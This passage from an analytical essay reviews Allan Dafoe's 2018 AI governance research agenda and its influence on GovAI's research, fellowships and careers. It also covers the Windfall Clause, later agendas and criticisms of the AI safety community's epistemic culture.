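| Contractual standard | General wording leaves the details until later | A company must make its "best efforts" to report profits fairly |
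| Renegotiation | The parties drop old duties and expect to agree on new ones | They choose new brackets if nobody can measure world output |
| Third-party resolution | An outsider makes a binding decision | A panel decides whether a tax replaces the Clause |

A reluctant company could exploit each tool that makes an agreement more flexible. For example, its lawyers could argue that transformative AI is itself the kind of drastic change that should release the company from the agreement. Outside decision-makers would reduce this danger only if they were independent of a company with trillions of dollars.

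### Commitments and research since 2020

A company that signed a Windfall Clause would want people to know, because goodwill is one of the main rewards for signing. None of the best-known commitments by AI developers fits the proposal, but a less prominent developer may have signed something similar.

The closest arrangement is OpenAI's, which predates the full report. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss such caps as a possible variation on the Clause. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. This resembles O'Keefe and colleagues' idea of paying in shares, but the extra shares depend on OpenAI's share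 price rather than its share of world output, and people outside the company have no say in how the nonprofit spends the money.

OpenAI committed to its caps early, as Dafoe recommends, but dropped them after six years, before it had earned any windfall. To be enforced, a Windfall Clause would need a party outside the company with both the legal right and the will to object to such a change.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That could be a very large sum, but the pledge is personal and doesn't bind the company's other shareholders.

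The proposal has had more visible influence on research and advocacy. According to GovAI, it inspired the Partnership on AI to start its Shared Prosperity Initiative. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds the Clause to a model of competition between developers and finds that companies often benefit from joining, especially when the competition is more dangerous.

Sharing the windfall could also make development safer by reducing enmity between rivals. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, more enmity makes disaster more likely. But the rivals would have to believe that the winner would pay and that they would benefit.

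*Democratising AI* (2023) describes the Clause as a middle way to share AI profits and also raises a different reason for sharing them. Generative AI depends on centuries of human writing and art, so the people whose work went into it may deserve compensation. The Clause would give them nothing while a company's profits stayed below 0.1% of world output, however much of their work it had used.

Other papers took up the conflict between security and autonomy. In 2019 Bostrom published "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which GovAI summarizes as the idea that at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. In 2020 Andrew Trask, Dafoe and others proposed "structured transparency", a set of methods that allow data to be used for one agreed purpose while the rest stays private. If such methods let inspectors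 check an AI project without reading all its secrets, the world could become more secure while giving up less autonomy.

Companies have also begun to ask the public about values. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. The exercise was a practical way to find out what people want from AI, but it covered only one country and one product, and Anthropic was free to ignore the answers.

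## How far the agenda shaped the field's early research

Because the agenda covers so much, the dates of GovAI's studies are better evidence of its influence than their topics. But the dates aren't conclusive, because Dafoe, who wrote the agenda, also co-wrote many of the papers.

### Research before and after August 2018

The table lists the main studies in order of publication. A dash means that the start date is unclear.

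| Study | Question from the agenda | Method | Under way by | Published | Dafoe a co-author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Are close races more dangerous? | Formal model | – | 2013 | No |
| Grace and colleagues | When will AI outperform people? | Survey of researchers | May 2016 | 2017 | Yes |
| Brundage and colleagues | What are the near-term security threats? | Expert workshop | February 2017 | 2018 | Yes |
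| Ding | How capable is China? | Policy analysis and index | – | 2018 | No |
| Garfinkel and Dafoe | Does AI favor attack or defense? | Formal models | August 2018 | 2019 | Yes |
| Zhang and Dafoe | What does the public think? | Opinion survey | July 2017 | 2019 | Yes |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | What risks come from competition itself? | Conceptual argument | – | 2019 | Yes |
| Leung | When do states take control? | Historical cases | – | 2019 | No |
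| O'Keefe and colleagues | Can people agree to share future wealth? | Legal proposal | – | 2020 | Yes |
| Shevlane and Dafoe | When should research be closed? | Conceptual framework | – | 2020 | Yes |
| Ding and Dafoe | Which technologies are strategic? | Theory and historical cases | – | 2020 | Yes |
| Zaidi and Dafoe | Can rivals agree on international control? | Historical case | – | 2021 | Yes |
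| Stafford and colleagues | Are close races more dangerous? | Formal model | – | 2022 | Yes |

Dafoe cites the first five studies in version 1.0, so for these he was recording work that already existed, at least in draft. He also cites a review of cryptography by Garfinkel and reading lists by Zwetsloot and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, another GovAI affiliate.

Two of the 2019 studies also had earlier origins. Zhang and Dafoe ran their pilot in the month of the agenda's first draft. Leung finished her doctorate in July 2019, less than a year after version 1.0, and doctoral students usually choose their subject well before their final year.

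Four later studies are the most likely to have been influenced by the agenda, because each takes up something specific in it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe expanded a paragraph on systemic risk into an article. O'Keefe and colleagues turned a suggestion about sharing wealth into a draft contract. Zaidi and Dafoe studied the nuclear negotiations that Dafoe had recommended as a case study. Stafford and colleagues tested a claim about races that Dafoe had called only plausible.

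Dafoe co-wrote all four, so they mainly show that he followed his own plan. He might have proposed the same projects to the same people even if he had never published the agenda. The written list could still have helped, for example by letting a new colleague pick a question without waiting to talk to him.

In a working paper that GovAI lists for 2020, Nathan Calvin and Jade Leung, writing without Dafoe, examined how companies and governments handle intellectual property in AI. The topic closely matches one of the agenda's questions, but Leung already worked at GovAI and had commented on the agenda, so she was hardly an independent reader.

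Citations by people outside GovAI are evidence that the agenda had readers, but they don't show that it determined what those readers studied. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite it to discuss a definition. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) cites it for its division of the field. Dafoe cites it in his handbook chapter as an overview. A citation in one of GovAI's own papers would be even weaker evidence of the agenda's influence, since GovAI's researchers could hear Dafoe's questions from him directly.

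Events also set some of the topics. After OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 in February 2019, Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about publishing AI research. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS began to require a statement on the broader impact of every submitted paper in 2020, GovAI researchers helped write a guide to these statements and wrote a paper about the requirement. In spring 2020, Shevlane, Garfinkel and Dafoe applied their ideas about privacy to apps that trace coronavirus infections.

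A reader in 2018 could not have predicted from the agenda that GovAI would spend part of 2020 advising computer scientists on a conference form.

### A count of GovAI's publications

If the agenda directed GovAI's work as a whole, one might expect the group to divide its effort roughly as Dafoe divided his pages. The annual reports for 2018, 2019 and 2020 contain 40 entries for research reports and academic publications. GovAI doesn't sort them by cluster, so the count below is unofficial and uses these rules:

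- Different versions of the same study count once, which leaves 31 of the 40 entries.
- The agenda itself and a reading list don't count, which leaves 29.
- Each study belongs to the cluster with the chapter closest to its main question.
- Studies of the field as a whole, or of subjects other than AI, stay outside the clusters.
- Opinion articles, blog posts and the separate lists of affiliates' work don't count.

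Seven studies fall outside the clusters. Two are about coercion between states, one is about women's suffrage and peace, and one is about tracing engineered pathogens. Two more, including Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", are about catastrophic risk from any source. The seventh is Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper on near-term and long-term research. The other 22 divide as follows.

| Cluster | Fairly clear cases | Borderline cases |
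|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | Survey of AI researchers; open problems in cooperative AI | Offense-defense scaling; Ding's report on China |
| AI politics | Malicious use; China's interests in AI; American opinion; Leung's thesis; intellectual property; antitrust and national security; strategic assets | Publication of AI research; data efficiency; verifiable claims; structured transparency; technical standards |
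| AI ideal governance | Policy for superintelligent AI; stable agreements; Brundage's case for conditional optimism | Windfall Clause; centralized governance; NeurIPS impact statements |

The next table compares the result with the length of each part of the agenda. The last column leaves out the chapter on AI safety.

| Cluster | Studies | Share of studies | Share of pages | Share without safety |
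|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | 4 | 18% | 51% | 36% |
| AI politics | 12 | 55% | 38% | 50% |
| AI ideal governance | 6 | 27% | 11% | 14% |

GovAI published much less on the technical landscape, and more on ideal governance, than the space the agenda gives each topic would suggest. The result for politics is less certain because it depends on how borderline studies are classified. Of the five borderline studies in the politics cluster, four could count as technical and one, on standards, as ideal governance. Moving all five would leave the clusters almost equal, with eight technical studies and seven in each of the others. Moving the other clusters' borderline studies into politics instead would raise its total to 17.

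The count also gives Leung's doctoral thesis the same weight as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the report on verifiable claims, which had 59 authors. According to GovAI, OpenAI researchers led that report, and the contributors included only three GovAI researchers and six affiliates. The list for 2018 is also incomplete, because Dafoe included only "some of the biggest pieces" from that year.

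Even so, the share of studies on politics grew over time. Six of the 22 studies were already on the 2018 list, and only one of those, the report on malicious use, belongs to politics. Of the 16 that first appeared on the 2019 and 2020 lists, 11 belong to politics. The agenda could have caused this shift, but a simpler explanation is that Dafoe mostly recruited political scientists and lawyers, who chose questions they knew how to answer.

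On the technical side, none of the 22 studies is mainly an attempt to build the "AI production function" that Dafoe wanted for predicting progress. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy came closer in 2020. She used the human brain as a guide to estimate when AI developers would be able to afford enough computing power to train a transformative system. In his handbook chapter, Dafoe calls this the most rigorous attempt of its kind so far. Cotra worked outside GovAI, and the similarity between her problem and Dafoe's doesn't show that she got the idea from him.

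Dafoe co-wrote 13 of the 22 studies, including 9 of the 16 newer ones, so his own interests could explain much of the resemblance between the agenda and GovAI's output.

### Courses, fellowships and careers

The agenda's use in teaching was more visible. Dafoe presented it to Oxford's international relations colloquium in October 2018, seven weeks after version 1.0. AGI Safety Fundamentals, a program of introductory courses, later used parts of it in the fourth week of its governance course. Students could listen to a recording of Dafoe's *“International Security” and “AI Ideal Governance” Sections of “AI Governance”*.

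The organizers left out the technical landscape and domestic politics. They may have covered those subjects in other weeks. Dafoe's questions about arms races and institutions are also easier to keep using than a 2018 summary of AI progress. He had promised to update the agenda as the field changed, but people still cite version 1.0.

GovAI also trained researchers. It started a fellowship in 2019 and reports that it accepted five of more than 250 applicants for the first summer. In 2020 it accepted seven fellows, about 5% of applicants, which implies roughly 140 applications. Its core team grew from five researchers in 2018 to nine in 2020.

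The number of applicants shows strong demand for a way into the field, but the agenda was only one possible cause. Applicants could also have heard of GovAI from the 80,000 Hours podcast, press coverage of the report on malicious use or the group's talks at effective altruism conferences.

Many of the first cohort later took jobs from which they could influence AI companies or governments.

| Researcher | Early work | Later positions |
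|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | The agenda | Google DeepMind |
| Jade Leung | History of strategic technologies | OpenAI; UK AI Security Institute; adviser to the British prime minister |
| Miles Brundage | Malicious use of AI | OpenAI, until 2024 |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Windfall Clause | OpenAI; Institute for Law & AI |
| Remco Zwetsloot | Structural risk | CSET; Horizon Institute for Public Service |
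| Jeffrey Ding | China's AI strategy | George Washington University |
| Baobao Zhang | Public opinion | Syracuse University |
| Ben Garfinkel | Offense-defense balance | Director of GovAI |

Leung's career is probably the clearest case of early governance research leading to practical responsibility. She left OpenAI in October 2023 to join the British government's new AI safety institute, where she led work on tests for dangerous capabilities. She was its chief technology officer until September 2026 and is now its vice chair.

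These careers are evidence of the group's influence, but weaker evidence of the agenda's. A program with so many applicants will pick people who might have reached such positions anyway. GovAI's funding, Oxford affiliation and contacts in the laboratories also gave them opportunities that the agenda alone could not.

Much of the work on Dafoe's questions was being done elsewhere by the time the Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. GovAI had left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit, the same year Dafoe joined DeepMind and Garfinkel took over from him. In its final statement, the institute said that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew the contracts of its remaining staff.

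### Later ways of dividing the field

Perry and Uuk published their article nine months after version 1.0. They adopted the three clusters but argued that Dafoe had left out how governments make policy. They proposed a new subfield, "AI policymaking strategy", to study how a policy gets onto a government's agenda and how officials draft, adopt, carry out and evaluate it.

Perry and Uuk illustrate the gap with a policy to build a surveillance system that stops anyone from developing superintelligence. A researcher on ideal governance might ask whether the world should have such a system. Perry and Uuk ask whether a legislature would pass the policy, whether the final law would still do what its designers intended, and whether officials would gradually use the system for other purposes.

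They also argue that different policies produce different kinds of politics. A basic income to cushion unemployment would move money between classes and probably divide the whole country. Safety standards for AI would mainly interest companies, regulators and experts, so a government might be able to adopt them much sooner, even if both policies would reduce risk. The agenda lacks this kind of practical advice about which policies to pursue first.

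Matthijs Maas, whom Dafoe had thanked in the agenda, replaced its clusters with problems, options and proposals in his 2023 literature review, *Advanced AI governance*. The review keeps the "technical landscape" as a subheading under problems. It divides Dafoe's politics cluster between the conditions in which companies develop AI and the actors who could govern it, and puts concrete institutions mostly under proposals.

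The two schemes differ mainly in how people can use them. Dafoe's helps a political scientist or an economist find questions that suit their training. Maas's lets a government official look up an actor, see what powers that actor has and find proposals for using them. For instance, the official might look under AI companies for ways a regulator or an investor could influence them.

Maas defines the field as the "study and shaping" of governance systems, whereas Dafoe's definition mentions only study. But in *Advanced AI governance*, five years after the agenda, Maas still finds more organized research on the problem than on concrete proposals. By then the field had grown too large for one person to survey, and he estimates that he covers at most about 70% of the work on many of the questions.

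Newer agendas are narrower or organized around a decision. In 2024 Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues published *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, which covers technical tools for governing AI, such as ways to verify what a developer has done. Dafoe had asked about verification in his chapters on safety and international security. Reuel and colleagues treat verification as an engineering field with its own list of problems.

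In 2025 Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute organized an agenda around four scenarios: an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI development, an American national project, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. They say they favor the halt. Readers who agree know which questions to start with, a choice Dafoe left to each researcher, but those who reject Barnett and Scher's view of the risks will find their priorities less useful.

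Of these later works, only Perry and Uuk's keeps the three clusters intact, and they thought a fourth was missing. Dafoe's definition of the field and many of his questions have lasted better.

### Dafoe's own revisions

In a 2020 essay on how AI governance research could do good, Dafoe described three perspectives on advanced AI. In the superintelligence perspective, the main concern is one system, or a few, that vastly outperform people. The "AI ecology" perspective involves many different systems, some more like services or corporations than independent agents. In the third, AI is a general purpose technology that could transform society even if no system ever resembled a superhuman mind.

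The choice of perspective affects where to work. If superintelligence is likely to emerge soon from a system that rapidly improves itself, it makes sense to concentrate on the laboratories most likely to build it. If AI instead changes the world as engines or electricity did, experts on nuclear weapons, trade and elections have more to contribute. Dafoe wanted a mixture because he was unsure which perspective would prove most useful. The laboratory scenario in the 2018 agenda is closest to the first perspective, but many of the agenda's questions fit the third.

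His more surprising revision was to reject the "product model" of research, in which a project's value lies mainly in its written answer. That model suits vaccine research, where people know in advance what they want researchers to produce. He estimated that in AI governance perhaps 80% of the value comes from other results, such as researchers' knowledge, reputation and contacts, and the training of newcomers.

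Dafoe gave the international control of nuclear weapons as an example. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped people such as Leo Szilard think about the danger. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, disputes over Eastern Europe and the personalities involved, which nobody could have predicted decades earlier. Dafoe concluded that any plan for international control of AI written many years ahead was "almost guaranteed to fail". He still thought making such plans would prepare people to write a better one when the time came.

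This is a plausible account of how experts become useful in a crisis, and Leung's career fits it. But Dafoe doesn't explain how he arrived at 80%. If he is right, a project whose paper nobody uses could still deliver most of what he hoped for, which makes failure hard to detect. The estimate was also convenient for him, because he directed a research group that wanted to grow. To test it, someone would have to compare GovAI's fellows with applicants it narrowly rejected, and see whether the fellows had more influence on important decisions or made better ones.

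If plans made long in advance nearly always fail, GovAI's own proposal to draft a contract now for profits in 2060 also seems risky. But Dafoe's claim was about international control, and O'Keefe had already suggested leaving some terms open until people know more.

In his 2022 handbook chapter, Dafoe stopped using the clusters to organize the subject. He analyzed AI as a general purpose technology, an information technology and an intelligence technology, and then asked how well existing institutions fit the problems it creates. He kept his four catastrophic risks but broadened two of them. "Robust totalitarianism" became part of a group that also includes inequality and political turbulence. He also compared controlling AI with controlling armies, corporations and political parties, an older problem that societies have only partly solved.

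The handbook chapter also has a better answer to people who care mainly about present harms. Dafoe recommends "scalable governance", which means solving urgent problems in ways that will also help with extreme ones later. For example, requiring companies to report serious accidents could protect today's customers and give regulators practice before the accidents become catastrophic. In 2018 he had valued near-term problems mostly for what they could teach, but by 2022 he wanted a field that welcomed people with different motives.

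### Too many questions, too little advice

Several readers have wanted more direction than Dafoe gave. One was Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking and whom Dafoe had thanked in the agenda. In December 2020 he wrote that it was hard to know which intermediate goals would clearly improve the chances of a good outcome. Stricter regulation in the United States and Europe, for instance, might make AI safer or give an advantage to countries with lower standards.

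After more than two years of research, one of the field's largest funders still didn't know what to ask governments to do. Muehlhauser was describing the state of the field, not reviewing the agenda, but his point suggests that a broad list of questions was unlikely to produce usable advice soon.

Dafoe could reply that the questions were hard, which is convincing. He could also reply that his essay justifies building expertise before anyone has the answers, but this would be more convincing if he had set a date by which the expertise should lead to recommendations.

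GovAI did offer some definite advice, however. According to GovAI, Leung, Dafoe and Fischer argued from history in 2019 that export controls are a poor tool for a technology like AI unless governments use them very carefully. Peter Cihon recommended ways to influence international AI standards. In 2020 GovAI sent the European Commission its views on regulating AI.

The advice on export controls also shows the limits of such influence. Three years later, the United States made controls on advanced chips a central part of its AI policy, so American officials evidently reached a different conclusion. That doesn't prove the advice wrong, since the controls have had costs as well as benefits.

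### A small community with shared funders

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues make a broader criticism in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have formed a single community that produces knowledge about AI safety. Its members advise each other on careers, make forecasts, publish research and award prizes, and these activities reinforce one another. Members who take jobs in companies, universities and government bring the community's assumptions with them.

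GovAI's early history fits much of this description. Open Philanthropy helped fund the work, and its staff commented on the agenda. GovAI reports that Garfinkel shared many of his internal documents with Open Philanthropy. Dafoe published his 2020 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it won a prize and received more votes than any other post that month. The first cohort then went to work at the AI laboratories whose governance they had studied.

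In a close research community, slow progress can look like agreement. If the same people help choose the questions, fund the research, judge the answers and hire the researchers, they may never hear from anyone who thinks the questions are wrong. Dafoe wrote the agenda for readers who already put extreme risks first, and people AI was already harming had no comparable say in choosing its questions.

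There is also evidence that GovAI was open to criticism and outside views. Its researchers published in established journals such as *Security Studies* and the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, where political scientists outside the community could reject their work. Garfinkel publicly criticized some of the classic arguments for AI risk, partly for relying on vague concepts and toy thought experiments. In 2020 GovAI helped organize a workshop whose speakers included Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji, both known for research on present harms from AI. It also held public discussions with economists such as Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz.

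These examples are stronger evidence against the charge that nobody tested GovAI's conclusions than against the criticism of its choice of questions. A reviewer can find a mistake in a model of an arms race, but usually isn't asked whether the money should have gone to a study of biased policing. More varied funding would help address the second criticism, as would giving critics a say before an agenda is written.
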